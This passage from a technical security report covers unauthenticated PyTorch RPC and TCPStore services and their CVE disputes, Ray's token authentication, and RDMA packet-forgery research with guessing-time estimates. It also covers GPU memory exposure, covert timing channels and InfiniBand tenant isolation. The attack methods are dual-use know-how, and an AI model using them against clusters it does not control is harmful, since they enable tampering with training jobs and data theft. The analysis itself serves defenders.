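RPC could check who the caller is and still do its job. SSH, the standard tool for logging in to remote machines, is also designed to run commands that callers send, but it requires a key or password first. If an SSH server let everyone in, its developers could not defend that by saying that SSH is meant to run remote commands. PyTorch's developers could fairly reply that RPC, unlike SSH, comes with no promise of authentication, but their defence would then depend on whether users know this.

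#### The documentation says so

The warning in PyTorch's security policy makes clear that RPC does not check its callers. It existed by 1 October 2024, when Bonaccorso linked to it, but the researcher had reported the flaw almost six months earlier. The warning counts for less if the maintainers added it in response to that report. It is also in a file in the source code repository, which people can easily miss when they install PyTorch and start a job.

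Under the CVE rules, issuers should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities unless they are "consistently well-documented and widely-known". PyTorch's warning plausibly meets the first condition, but the history of these reports casts doubt on the second. Three parties separately reported the vLLM problem, and Huntr published a second CVE for RPC more than five months after rejecting the first. Bounty payments for new findings may explain some of this, but it still suggests that many people who work in security did not know about the behaviour or did not accept it.

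The TCPStore case is harder for PyTorch to defend. The policy warns that the distributed features accept connections from anywhere, but an operator who enters a private address will reasonably expect the service to listen only there. The rules advise issuers to count defaults with "surprising, or unexpected security behavior" as vulnerabilities, and this default surprised even the developers of a major program built on PyTorch.

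#### Operators keep the network private

Whether they do so in practice varies from one cluster to another. Even a private network does not stop an attack by a local user or a member node.

vLLM's operators also tried to do what PyTorch asks of them, and the TCPStore's behaviour undid their effort. To rely on this step of the argument, an operator needs a firewall that blocks the port on every other interface, and has to know that the firewall is necessary.

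#### So there is no flaw

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability partly as an exploitable weakness that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, and partly as behaviour that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". The definition does not specify whose policy counts. PyTorch's developers can say that no caller can violate their explicit policy because it contains no guarantees, but a cluster's operator has an implicit policy that strangers should not run programs on it.

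The rule on insecure defaults does not fit RPC neatly either, because a default implies that the user could choose something safer, and PyTorch's RPC has no authentication to turn on. Under the rules, issuers who still find a case unclear after a serious effort should lean towards assigning a number, so that people can at least identify and discuss the problem.

On balance, RPC has a documented design weakness, and reasonable people can disagree about whether it deserves a CVE. The entry, CVE-2024-48063, was marked as disputed, which fits better than rejection because readers can see both the behaviour and the objection. The TCPStore's handling of a private address looks more like an ordinary vulnerability.

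### Ray and other frameworks

Other projects take a similar position. TensorFlow's security policy describes its distributed server in nearly the same terms, as meant for internal communication and without authorization or encryption. In JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, processes connect to a coordinator at a given address, and the standard start-up function takes no password or key. MPI, a standard for exchanging messages, leaves authentication to the software that implements it and the system that launches the processes.

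The company Anyscale long took the same view of Ray, its open-source framework for spreading Python programs over many machines, but has partly changed course. Ray's *Security* still tells users that Ray runs whatever code it receives and that operators must isolate the cluster from outside. In November 2025, however, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) announced a check that it called "a missing layer" in Ray's security. Every machine and client presents a shared secret, the token, and Ray drops requests without it. The check covers requests between Ray's components as well as the interfaces people use.

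Version 2.52 introduced the check but left it off by default. VulnCheck, a security company, issued CVE-2025-34351 for that default within a week of Saglam's announcement, and rejected it five days later. This time the notice included a reason. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351*, a dispute procedure found no valid vulnerability "based on the vendor's product security model". A second reason was added a week later, that the entry conflicted with an older one. The ruling supports PyTorch's side of the argument because it was based on what the software's maker had promised.

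Ray's developers later changed the default anyway. According to Ray's guide to the feature, version 2.59 turns authentication on by default for clusters that run on one machine, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters. Under the new default, an operator who starts a cluster by hand without a token gets an error. Operators can still turn authentication off, but Ray then logs a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster's ports can run code on it. PyTorch's equivalent warning is in a policy file, where users have to look for it.

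Ray's use of token authentication weakens the argument that performance rules out authentication, at least for control messages, although Saglam gives no measurements of the overhead. Ray's example does not show that gradients could be authenticated with little overhead, and a Ray token does not protect PyTorch's own ports if a Ray job opens them. The token never expires, and every machine in the cluster has the same one. Ray sends it unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption, so someone observing the link could copy and reuse it. Ray's developers also tell users to keep the network isolated.

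### What a withdrawn CVE does to scanners

Many organisations learn about vulnerabilities from scanners, which compare installed software with lists of affected versions. Scanners handled the PyTorch entries badly because they look for versions that need upgrading, and in these cases there was no reliable version to upgrade to.

Some scanners kept flagging PyTorch after the rejection. In a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan*, a user described upgrading from 2.2.2 to 2.4.1 because the Black Duck scanner had flagged the library as high-risk. The alert came back because Black Duck had its own entry for the flaw. PyTorch developers replied that the user could carry on if the environment was trusted, and the team that ran the scanner removed the flag by hand. Removing it may well have been right for this project, but no one in the thread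 mentioned checking which ports were open or who could reach them, and whether the flag was wrong depends on those facts.

The databases behind such tools also disagree. Benatto's Red Hat entry was still open in November 2025, more than a year after the rejection, and still listed 2.2.2 as the fix. Another vendor, Checkmarx, rates the rejected CVE 10 out of 10 in *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in a Command ('Command Injection')*. NVD hides rejected entries from its default search results and has replaced the description with only the rejection notice. One engineer may therefore see a critical alert for a CVE that another doesn't find when searching the official database.

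False reassurance is the more dangerous result. OSV's entry for CVE-2024-48063 lists PyTorch 2.5.0 as the fixed version, but Debian lists 2.6.0 as unfixed. A scanner that relies on OSV's range will stop reporting the problem after an upgrade to 2.5.0, even though the upgraded job may still accept the same unauthenticated calls. The team would then record the flaw as fixed while the port remained open.

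Operators have to check the running job instead, to see whether it starts RPC or a TCPStore, which interfaces those services listen on and which machines can connect. vLLM's guide recommends a firewall that blocks all incoming connections except those to the user-facing port, and that lets only trusted machines reach the internal ports. A training job usually has no users to serve, so its firewall can admit only the other machines in the job.

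## What does an RDMA network card check before it accepts a packet?

Once two ranks have connected their network cards, PyTorch and NCCL no longer handle individual packets. The receiving card accepts or rejects each one by comparing a few numbers in the packet with numbers in its own tables. None of these numbers is a cryptographic proof, and anyone who can watch the traffic can copy them all. Two studies from ETH Zurich found that an attacker who cannot watch the traffic could often guess the numbers, because cards assigned them in a predictable order. But the studies date from 2021 and 2022, and their targets were storage systems and other RDMA applications, not training jobs.

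### The checks, in order

In the sixteen-rank job from earlier, rank 7 on machine A writes its gradients directly into a buffer that rank 8 prepared on machine B. *NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) gives the order in which B's card checks a packet from such a write. The table adds the size of each field.

| Check | What the card looks at | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Checksums | One checksum for the whole journey | 32 bits |
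| | One checksum for each link | 16 bits on InfiniBand, 32 on Ethernet |
| Connection | The sender's network address | 16 bits on InfiniBand, 32 on RoCE v2 with IPv4 |
| | The number of the receiving queue pair | 24 bits |
| Sequence | The packet sequence number | 24 bits |
| Memory access | The memory key | 32 bits |
| | What the region's owner has allowed | Not in the packet |
| | The address and length of the write | 64 and 32 bits |

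Each packet carries two checksums. One covers the parts of the packet that stay the same from sender to receiver, and each switch recalculates the other. Both are meant to detect bits flipped by electrical noise.

The card then looks for a matching entry in its table of open connections. The table identifies each connection by the number of the receiving queue pair and the address of the machine at the other end, so the card rejects a packet with the right queue pair number but the wrong source address. The packet's partition key must also match.

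The card next checks the packet's sequence number. Each packet on a connection has a number one higher than the packet before it, and after the highest value the count returns to zero. At 400 gigabits per second, with packets of 4,096 bytes, the count restarts about every 1.4 seconds. Manufacturers of commercial cards do not disclose how the cards perform this check internally, but the open design *RoCE BALBOA* keeps one table with each partner's IP address and port and another with the sequence number that should arrive next. It checks each arriving packet against the second table and either passes it on or drops it.

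For an ordinary message, these checks are enough, and the card puts the contents into the next buffer the receiving program has set aside. Rank 7's gradients need more checks, because rank 7 specifies where in B's memory they go. The first packet of each write therefore has an extra header with a memory key, an address and a length. Later packets of the same write have no key, and the card continues writing where the previous packet ended.

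The card uses the key to find the memory region. It checks that the region's owner allows remote writing and that the whole write fits inside the region. The region and the queue pair must also belong to the same protection domain, a group of queue pairs and memory regions that a program sets up for use together. Slides from the Linux networking conference Netdev call the domain "the isolation container". If every check passes, the card writes the data to memory without notifying the processor.

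The standard transport header and end-to-end checksum of a RoCE v2 packet together take up only 16 bytes, according to *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues, 2026). A cryptographic tag of the usual length would add another 16 bytes.

### Why a match does not identify the sender

Anyone can calculate a checksum, because its formula is public and uses no key. In the four-GPU example at the start, someone who changed rank 0's 1 to a 9 in transit could calculate a new checksum for the altered packet, and it would pass the receiving card's check. A message authentication code, the cryptographic counterpart of a checksum, is calculated with a secret key, so an attacker without the key cannot produce a valid code for the altered packet.

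The other numbers work more like passwords, but they are visible in the packets. A link observer who copies one packet from rank 7 learns the number of B's queue pair and can find the next sequence number by adding one. The first packet of a write also contains the memory key and the address. Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, who designed an encrypted form of RDMA called sRDMA, therefore consider such access tokens weak protection. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* explains that a remote machine needs only a valid key and the right address to read or write, with no authentication at a higher level.

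The card checks that the sender has the right key, but it cannot determine which program sent the packet or how that program got the key. NVIDIA's security overview for InfiniBand describes keys as unique values that "authenticate the initiator of a request", but they do so only in this limited sense.

The operating system cannot check or log the packets, because they never pass through it. Xing and Hsu, who worked on using network switches to secure RDMA, list the lack of audit trails as one of RDMA's problems. After a suspected break-in, an investigator would normally find no record on machine B of which writes its card had accepted.

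### How predictable the numbers were

An attacker who cannot copy the numbers has to guess them. In *ReDMArk*, Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues (2021) examined how hard guessing is and concluded that the existing protections fail against attackers both inside the network and on the machines it connects. In a talk at an industry workshop, Taranov (2021) summed up the project as four attacker models, ten vulnerabilities and six implemented attacks.

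The project assumed that an attacker who forges packets has administrator rights on a machine other than the two that share the connection. Such an attacker can build packets by hand and change the machine's network address. In this report's terms, the attacker could be a member node, or a co-tenant if segmentation fails.

Taranov and Rothenberger published the project's source code with a list of the ten vulnerabilities. Seven of them weaken particular checks:

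| What the card checks | Weakness | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Queue pair number | It rises steadily with each new queue pair | One recent number reveals others from the same card |
| Sequence number | It can start at a fixed value | A new connection's number is easy to guess |
| Memory key | Keys have too little randomness, the generator starts from a fixed state, and users share it | The attacker's own key helps to predict someone else's |
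| Address | Memory regions lie one after another | One address helps to find the next |
| Protection domain | One domain can cover all queue pairs | A key works through more connections than it should |

The other three are the lack of encryption and authentication, the limited means of detecting an attack, and implicit on-demand paging, which lets a program make its entire address space available to the card in one step. A single key can then cover far more memory than the programmer intended to share.

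*A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) had already reported that ConnectX-3, ConnectX-4 and ConnectX-5 cards from Mellanox, now part of NVIDIA, generated memory keys in a predictable sequence. It also noted that most RDMA storage systems register a few large memory regions instead of many small ones, so an attacker has fewer keys to guess and each key gives access to more memory.

Even a key with no pattern would have fewer possible values than its length suggests. In the Linux kernel mailing list's *RDMA/mana_ib* (2022), a developer explains that 8 of the 32 bits are a rotating part of the key. That leaves 24 bits to tell regions apart, which allows about 16.8 million values instead of the 4.3 billion possible with 32 bits.

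#### From months to minutes

The best figures on queue pair numbers come from the later study, in which Taranov and colleagues tested 31 cards of five models. Every model assigned the numbers in sequence and returned to a fixed starting point after a restart. The starting points differed between cards, but all lay between 16 and 1,536.

To get a forged packet past the connection and sequence checks, an attacker needs the sender's address, which is not secret, and the right queue pair number and sequence number. The last two are 24 bits each, so there are 2^48 combinations, or about 280 trillion. The team's fastest tool tried all 16.8 million sequence numbers for one queue pair in 1.6 seconds. The table shows how long a complete search would take at that speed, ignoring the time needed to switch between queue pair numbers.

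| What the attacker knows about the queue pair number | Numbers left to try | Time for a complete search |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.8 million | 311 days |
| The card has created 2,000 queue pairs since it restarted | About 3,500 | 94 minutes |
| It is among the 100 numbers before a known one | 100 | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| The exact number | 1 | 1.6 seconds |

On average, the attacker would succeed in half the time shown. The second row assumes only that the card started numbering queue pairs at 1,536 or lower, as every card in the test did. The third assumes that the attacker recently obtained a queue pair number from the same card, for example by connecting to another service on that machine.

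An attacker can keep guessing the sequence number, because wrong guesses do not disturb the victim's connection. But under the rules for reliable connections, the receiving card answers a write that has the wrong memory key with an error, and the connection stops working. The attacker therefore cannot try millions of keys unnoticed. Predictable keys are especially valuable to the attacker, who may get only one attempt before the job fails.

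### How an ordinary user can forge packets

On a normal TCP connection, the operating system prevents one user's program from posing as another's by keeping their connections apart and letting only administrators build packets by hand. RDMA cards do not let anyone build InfiniBand packets by hand, so researchers had thought it impossible to forge them. Taranov and colleagues found that a user without administrator rights could forge packets on both InfiniBand and RoCE by exploiting two gaps in the design.

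An RDMA packet contains the number of the receiving queue pair but not that of the sending one. The designers left it out because a connection has only two ends, so the receiver can store the sender's number when the connection begins. That reasoning holds only if no one else can send to the same receiving queue pair, but none of the tested cards prevented a user from creating a second queue pair with the same destination as an existing one.

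Suppose rank 7 uses queue pair 900 on machine A to send to queue pair 1,200 on machine B. Another user of A creates queue pair 901 and also sets its destination to 1,200 on B. Packets from both leave through the same card, with the same source address and destination number. B's card cannot distinguish them, so it accepts a packet from the other user if the sequence number is right. B also cannot detect queue pair 901 beforehand, because creating it does not send B a message.

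The forgery can be hard to spot afterwards. If B's card accepts 16.8 million forged packets in a row, its sequence counter returns to its starting value, and the genuine sender can continue without an error. This works best on a quiet connection. During a training step, rank 7 would be sending its own packets, and the two streams would probably collide and cause errors.

#### Why IPsec did not help

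The forged packets in this attack still got through when the team connected two ConnectX-6 Dx cards over IPsec, a standard for encrypting and authenticating internet traffic.

IPsec worked as designed, but it authenticates machines, not users. An administrator sets its rules for the path between two addresses, so packets from both users of machine A enter the same encrypted channel, and B's card correctly verifies that they come from A. IPsec rules can often separate programs by port number, but all RoCE v2 traffic has the same destination port, and IPsec does not interpret the queue pair number inside the packet. The earlier project's tool could not get through the channel because it built packets by hand, and IPsec's rules could detect and drop them.

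#### Forging packets from another machine

An administrator of a third machine can use the same method, but that machine must first take on A's address, or B's card will not find a matching connection. On RoCE, administrators can normally set their machine's IP address. On InfiniBand, people generally believed that only the subnet manager could change addresses.

Taranov and colleagues found that an administrator could change a card's InfiniBand address from the machine itself. The subnet manager detected the change and restored the correct address, but this could take several seconds. On their own cluster, the delay was always long enough to forge packets. IPsec stops this version of the attack because the third machine does not have the keys for the channel between A and B.

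### Which clusters the findings apply to

To forge packets, an ordinary user needs an account on one of the two connected machines. The attacker and the victim must also share a physical card, without virtualisation that gives each a separate virtual card. Large training jobs usually occupy whole machines, so a stranger would not normally have an account there. The danger is greater on shared research clusters and where several containers use one card. An attacker outside the network would first need a route to the fabric. Someone who can observe traffic on the link does not have to guess anything.

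The researchers tested their attacks on two widely used remote storage programs, where forged packets gave an ordinary user access to disks that should have been off limits. They expect the RDMA weaknesses to affect other applications too, which is plausible because the card applies the same checks whatever the packets contain. But the storage tests do not show what forged packets would do to a training job, which might crash, continue with altered numbers or hardly be affected.

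The hardware is also getting old. The five models were Mellanox's ConnectX-3, ConnectX-5 and ConnectX-6 Dx and two Broadcom cards. Current GPU clusters often use newer cards, such as NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 and ConnectX-8. A manufacturer could also release a firmware update that makes the numbers unpredictable without changing the packet format, so the search times above may not apply to new or updated cards.

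Other weaknesses are harder to remove. Cards could refuse to create a second queue pair with the same destination, but they might need to search all their connections each time a program opened a new one. Refusals would also reveal which destinations other people were using. Adding the sender's queue pair number to each packet would make the packet four bytes longer and require a change to the standard.

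Recent papers indicate that the standard still has these gaps. Bångsbo and colleagues wrote in 2026 that RDMA has no built-in encryption or authentication. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, who designed an access-control system for RDMA clouds, argue that ordinary access-control lists do not suit the way queue pairs work. The recent papers are weaker evidence about the cards now on sale, because *RoCE BALBOA*'s account of the weaknesses relies on earlier studies, and Bångsbo and colleagues ran their experiments on ConnectX-3 cards, the oldest model in the 2022 test.

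Operators can test their own cards by creating a few queue pairs, noting their numbers, and repeating this after a restart. If the numbers are consecutive and start at the same value both times, the 2022 finding still applies. Even if they are not, users can still overload a shared card with valid requests, which is the subject of *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) and *MTRDMA* (2026).

### When the memory is on a GPU

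Without GPUDirect RDMA, an incoming gradient arrives in machine B's main memory, and B then copies it to the GPU. GPUDirect RDMA skips that copy. Avesani and colleagues explain that this reduces the processor's work and the traffic in main memory.

The card runs the same checks, but the memory key now gives access to a region of the GPU's memory. The training computation can also use the data as soon as it arrives, so software on the CPU no longer has a natural point at which to inspect it first.

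In some newer systems, the GPU issues the requests instead of the processor. *SigmaTrace* (2026), a study of how to monitor RDMA traffic, explains that programs on the GPU can instruct the network card directly when the queues are in GPU memory. NCCL recently gained an option that works this way, while AMD's version still relies on the processor for network operations. A monitoring tool that records only the processor's requests would miss those from the GPU.

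#### What NCCL registers

The data exposed by a stolen or guessed key depends on which memory NCCL has registered with the card. By default, NCCL registers its own buffers, usually 4 megabytes each, and moves data through them. A key to one buffer gives access to whatever is passing through it at that moment, such as part of a gradient, but not to the whole model. Much more data passes through over time, however, and the 256-megabyte gradient of Avesani and colleagues' small model would fill such a buffer about 60 times.

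An application can also register its own buffers with NCCL, which saves copying the data. A key to one of these buffers remains useful as long as the registration lasts. If the buffer contains a slice of the weights, the key covers that slice.

NCCL's public source code, in releases up to 2025, creates queue pairs directly and starts each connection's sequence numbers at zero, so the fixed-start weakness from the 2021 study applies. It does not use the RDMA connection manager, the standard software that Taranov and colleagues found chooses a random first sequence number. The fixed start helps an attacker mainly at the beginning of a connection, because the sequence number becomes hard to follow from outside once gradients are flowing.

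NCCL also puts all of a process's connections on one card into a single protection domain. A member node that legitimately connects to rank 8 could therefore use a key that rank 8 had given to a different rank. However, the queue pairs that carry the data allow remote writes but not remote reads, so the card would reject a forged read request sent to them, even one with a valid key.

#### How revealing GPU memory is

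A raw copy of GPU memory can be enough to reconstruct a model. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that PyTorch and vLLM keep weights in large, contiguous regions and read them in a predictable order. An attacker can use this to work out where each layer begins and what values it contains.

Jain and colleagues mention badly separated RDMA regions as one way for an attacker to reach this memory. But they tested their defence only with models that were answering users' requests, against spying on the connection between processor and GPU and against raw copies of GPU memory. They consider training a different case, because the weights keep changing and usually stay within a few tightly managed clusters. Their work shows why access to GPU memory would be valuable, but it doesn't show that anyone has taken weights from a training job over RDMA.

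### What an attacker can learn from timing

Some attacks need no forged packets. A network card stores recently used memory-table entries on its own chip. Fetching any other entry from the machine's main memory takes measurably longer. Attackers can time their own valid requests to find out whether someone else has just used the same entry. *Pythia* described such a leak on a ConnectX-4 card in 2019.

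This kind of leak reveals which memory a victim uses but not what is stored there. In a database, this may show which record somebody looked up, which can be sensitive. The leak is probably less useful against training, because the ranks use the same buffers in much the same order every round. At most, the attacker might learn when a job is communicating and how regularly.

An intruder who is already inside can also use timing to send data out. *Bankrupt Covert Channel* describes two cooperating programs that each have their own memory region on a third machine. One sends requests that slow down part of that machine's memory, and the other measures the delay in its own region. Every request is valid, and the performance counters of the processor and the network card did not reveal the exchange.

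On a public research cloud, the channel carried 74 kilobits per second. At that speed, a 200-gigabyte model with 100 billion weights would take about 250 days to send, but a 256-bit encryption key would take about 3.5 milliseconds.

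## What separates customers on a shared fabric, and does it hold in practice?

On a shared InfiniBand fabric, switches and network cards keep customers apart by dropping packets that carry the wrong partition label. This separation can hold even against a customer with administrator rights if the operator sets up the partitions correctly and protects the controller that assigns them. Much of that protection is off by default. In 2026, testers described two rented clusters where they could list machines that were not theirs, although they did not read any other customer's traffic.

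### The subnet manager

Machines on an InfiniBand network cannot communicate normally until the subnet manager has configured them. Every card and switch runs a small agent that carries out the manager's instructions. The manager regularly checks for machines that have joined, left or restarted, works out the routes between ports, and writes the results into tables on the switches and cards. NVIDIA presents this central control as a security advantage, because a machine does not choose its own address or partition.

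The subnet manager's instructions travel over the same cables as the gradients. They have their own lane and go to a reserved queue pair, but neither proves that the real subnet manager sent them. Oracle therefore assumed that any customer's machine could in principle generate the same packets and try to reprogram parts of the fabric.

Partitions do not prevent this. According to NVIDIA's guidelines, switches and cards check the partition label on every packet except subnet management packets. The exception is hard to avoid because the subnet manager has to reach a new card before assigning it to a partition.

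A machine could also try to become the subnet manager. A fabric may have standby managers that take over if the active one fails. When two managers detect each other, the one with the higher priority setting becomes active, or the one with the lower hardware identifier if their priorities are equal. An impostor that became the active manager could change every customer's partitions. To prevent this, operators can give the real managers a shared secret, the SM_Key, and a list of identifiers for the machines allowed to act as manager.

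### What each key protects

InfiniBand has a separate key for each kind of request. The table lists those that matter most for keeping customers apart.

| Key | What it protects | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| P_Key (partition key) | Ordinary traffic between ports | Customers' machines can reach each other |
| M_Key (management key) | The settings of each card and switch | A customer's machine can read or change them |
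| SM_Key | The role of subnet manager | An impostor can take over the network |
| SA_Key | Sensitive requests to the network's directory | A customer can alter the directory or look up other customers' machines |
| VS_Key | Functions that NVIDIA's diagnostic tools use | A customer can inspect devices that belong to others |
| AM_Key | The set-up of gradient summing inside switches | An unauthorized machine can change that set-up |

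The memory keys that a card checks before a remote write are separate from these, because the program that owns the memory issues them.

#### Partition keys and the two kinds of membership

The lower 15 bits of a 16-bit partition key identify the partition, and the top bit shows whether the port is a full or limited member. Full members can communicate with every member of the partition, but limited members can communicate only with full members.

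This difference matters most in the default partition, which every InfiniBand network has. The subnet manager uses it to offer its services, so every machine has to belong to it. If the manager is a full member, the customers' membership decides who can talk to whom:

| Customers' membership of the default partition | Customer to manager | Customer to another customer |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Allowed | Blocked |
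| Full | Allowed | Allowed |

Two customers with full membership in the default partition can reach each other through it, even if each also has a private partition. The keys for full and limited membership differ only in the top bit, with 0xffff for a full member and 0x7fff for a limited one. According to Oracle's documentation, all virtual machines on its Exadata database machines use the riskier full-membership key unless the operator sets up custom partitions.

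The setting can also affect a training job directly, because NCCL uses the first key in the port's table by default. If that key belongs to the default partition and everyone is a full member, the job may run in a partition that all customers share instead of the customer's private one.

#### Management keys

The subnet manager gives each card port a 64-bit M_Key, and each switch has one too. If a configuration request carries the wrong M_Key, the device drops the request and can alert the manager. The key also protects the partition tables, so an attacker who obtained it could change the partitions.

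The key has four protection levels. At level 0, anyone can read a device's settings without the key, including the key itself. Level 1 hides the key but still lets anyone read the other settings. At levels 2 and 3, the device refuses every request that lacks the key. NVIDIA recommends level 2.

The protection can also expire. When a device receives a wrong key, it reports this to the subnet manager. If the manager does not respond within a set time, called the lease period, the device stops enforcing the key so that a new manager can take over. NVIDIA recommends a lease of 60 seconds. An attacker who could keep the manager from answering for a minute might therefore remove the protection. A lease of zero never expires, but it prevents a new manager from taking over this way when the old one fails.

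#### Keys for the directory, the tools and the switches

A service called subnet administration runs alongside the subnet manager and works as the network's directory. Machines query it for information such as the path to another machine or the services available. Customers need some of this information, so the operator cannot simply block their queries. The SA_Key marks a request as trusted. NVIDIA requires it for sensitive operations such as adding or deleting records, and Oracle also requires it for queries about hardware identifiers.

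The VS_Key covers the diagnostic tools that engineers use to monitor cards and switches. The AM_Key belongs to SHARP, an NVIDIA technology that has switches do part of an all-reduce by adding up gradients as they pass through, so the GPUs have less to send. A controller sets up the summing with messages that carry the AM_Key, and the devices that do the summing use another key, which the controller creates for each job. The research company SemiAnalysis reported in November 2025 that very few clusters used SHARP, so a missing AM_Key would have affected few jobs then.

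A leaked M_Key or VS_Key opens only one device if the operator uses a separate key for each port. The AM_Key is the same across the whole network, and the SA_Key is the same for the whole network or for all of one customer's machines.

### Are customers "cryptographically" separated?

NVIDIA has described these keys inconsistently. Its guidelines state that the keys are access tokens and play no part in cryptographic operations. An earlier company post, *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads*, also says that they do not encrypt data. But in June 2026, NVIDIA wrote that customers on a shared fabric are "cryptographically and logically separated at the hardware level".

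The word "logically" is accurate, but "cryptographically" is not, at least in the usual sense that someone without a secret key cannot read or forge the data. The June post makes the claim while describing partition keys, which are labels that travel unencrypted in the packet. There are only 32,768 possible partition numbers, so an attacker could try them all. The M_Key is much longer, but the sender proves it has the key by including it in the message, so anyone who can see the message can copy it. The most favourable reading is that the software chooses some keys at random, perhaps with a cryptographic generator, which would make them hard to guess but would not encrypt or authenticate what customers send each other.

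The switch drops packets whose partition label is not on the list for that port, so a co-tenant who knows a neighbour's label still cannot use it. But someone who controls a switch can change the list, and someone observing a link can read both customers' traffic. Partitions therefore do not meet a requirement, such as one in a contract, to encrypt data in transit.

### How Oracle separates customers on InfiniBand

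Oracle's cloud is a good test of these controls because it rents out whole machines and gives customers administrator rights on them. When Oracle added InfiniBand for its clusters of NVIDIA GB200 GPUs, its engineers found that public documentation rarely went beyond overviews. They worked with the hardware vendor, read the specifications and tested the controls in a laboratory.

#### Partitions

When a customer creates a cluster, Oracle's control software assigns it an unused partition key. For each machine the customer rents, the software gives the subnet manager the hardware identifiers of the machine's network cards. The manager writes the partition key into the tables of those cards and of the switch ports next to them. The customer's machines are full members of their own partition and limited members of the default partition, so they can reach the manager but not other customers' machines.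 When the customer gives a machine back, the software removes that machine's identifiers from the partition. The software also regularly compares its records with the manager's.

Both the card and the switch enforce the partition. The card accepts only firmware with a valid signature, so a customer cannot install a version that ignores the rules. The switch's check is more reliable, because the customer controls the machine that contains the card but has no access to the switch.

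#### Copied hardware identifiers

The hardware identifier that Oracle's engineers found customers could change is a 64-bit number called a GUID. In its earlier post, NVIDIA described faking one as "nearly impossible", but its guidelines treat this as a real risk and warn that a compromised card could even identify itself as a switch.

Suppose customer B copies the identifier of a card in customer A's cluster. The subnet manager detects the duplicate but cannot determine which card is genuine, so it disconnects both, and A loses a machine through no fault of its own. If A's card is switched off, the subnet manager might not detect a duplicate, and B's card could end up in A's partition.

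Oracle solved this with a file that describes every link in the fabric. Each line gives a switch and port, the identifier that should appear there, the port and type of device at the other end, and the intended state of the link. The manager compares the network with the file. If A's identifier appears at B's port, the manager disables B's port and leaves A's alone.

The file is useful only if it stays correct. Oracle records the identifiers in the factory while it tests the racks, and its software updates the file when a card is replaced. An operator maintaining such a file by hand would have to change it after every repair, which could mean several times a day on a large cluster.

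#### Protecting the manager

According to Oracle, most InfiniBand installations use a single management key for the whole network. Oracle gives every switch and card its own key and changes all of them daily, so a stolen key gives access to only one device, for a day at most. Oracle's subnet manager runs at the highest priority and hands over control only to a manager with the correct SM_Key.

To protect the fabric when the subnet manager is briefly absent, Oracle also turned on a firewall in the firmware of customers' network cards, which stops their machines from sending any subnet management packets. Oracle locks this setting with a private key before the customer gets the machine, so even a customer with administrator rights cannot turn it off. The firewall reduces the danger of an expiring M_Key, because the customer's machine cannot send the packets needed to exploit it.

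Customers can still send other kinds of management packets, including requests to the directory. A flood of these could overwhelm the manager, so Oracle limits how many it accepts in total and from each machine.

The design addresses the main weaknesses of InfiniBand's control system, but the evidence that it works comes from Oracle, which reports no outside test. Oracle also does not discuss the attack in which Taranov and colleagues changed a card's network address for a few seconds. Its switches should still drop forged packets from another customer, because the partition label would be wrong. Partitions would not stop forged packets between two machines of the same customer, because the label would be right.

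### How Oracle admits machines to a RoCE fabric

In Oracle's RoCE clusters, by contrast, a machine has no access to the back-end network until the network has authenticated it with 802.1X, a standard that companies also use to control who can plug into an office network. Until then, a switch port that uses 802.1X normally accepts only the messages needed for authentication. After admitting the machine, Oracle's system configures the port for the customer's cluster, and the switch keeps the machine's traffic within that cluster.

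The system that makes these decisions is not on the back-end network it controls, so a customer's machine cannot send packets to it over that network. InfiniBand has no equivalent of 802.1X, and its specification requires the subnet manager to communicate with the cards over the fabric. Much of Oracle's extra work on InfiniBand made up for the lack of these two protections.

802.1X verifies a machine when it joins the network, but it doesn't verify the sender of each later packet or encrypt the gradients. Machines in the same cluster can therefore still impersonate each other in the ways that Taranov and colleagues demonstrated on RoCE. Not every RoCE network is set up like Oracle's, because operators have to configure 802.1X and the separation between customers themselves.

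### What operators have to turn on

Oracle built much of its design from features that NVIDIA offers to everyone, but an operator has to enable them. NVIDIA's *Infiniband Runbook*, a set-up guide for data centres with several customers, lists settings that the operator must change, including limited membership of the default partition, a separate M_Key for each port, protection level 2 and a random SA_Key. The operator also has to replace the default administrator password of Unified Fabric Manager (UFM), the NVIDIA software that contains the subnet manager. The new password can be as short as four characters, which is weak for an account that can change every customer's partition.

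NVIDIA's general checklist recommends changing the management keys every 24 hours, as Oracle does. It lists the topology file and the firmware firewall under "defense in depth", its heading for additional layers, but Oracle's experience suggests that both are basic requirements for an operator who rents whole machines to strangers. Without the file, an operator cannot reliably tell a copied identifier from the original.

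Partitions also have to change as customers come and go. NVIDIA's NCX Infra Controller program compares the actual partitions with the intended ones every 60 seconds by default. It removes cards that should no longer be in a partition, and it does not release a machine to a new customer until the removal has succeeded. It also raises an alert if a machine has full membership of the default partition. But it cannot make up for a badly configured subnet manager, and NVIDIA says the program's guarantees depend on the operator having secured UFM first.

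In June 2026, NVIDIA acknowledged that operators underuse InfiniBand's security features. It introduced three profiles that apply many settings at once:

| Profile | Intended use | What NVIDIA says it provides |
|---|---|---|
| General | A fabric with one customer | A basic configuration |
| Bare Metal Cloud | A fabric with several customers | Separation by partition keys |
| Secured Bare Metal Cloud | Several customers, with stricter security | Full protection by the management keys with random values, a list of permitted identifiers, and limits on management traffic |

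NVIDIA says a profile cuts the work from hours or days to minutes. A related tool checks the configuration and gives it a security score. If the profiles work as described, they should prevent many mistakes from setting each key by hand.

The middle profile is a doubtful choice for a public cloud. NVIDIA lists full protection of the management keys only under the secured profile, and one of those keys, the M_Key, stops a customer from changing the partitions. Even the secured profile's feature list doesn't include a topology file or the firmware firewall. A list of permitted identifiers does not replace the topology file, because a copied identifier would be on the list. One click could not produce a reliable topology file, because somebody has to confirm which card belongs at which port.

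### What testers found on rented clusters

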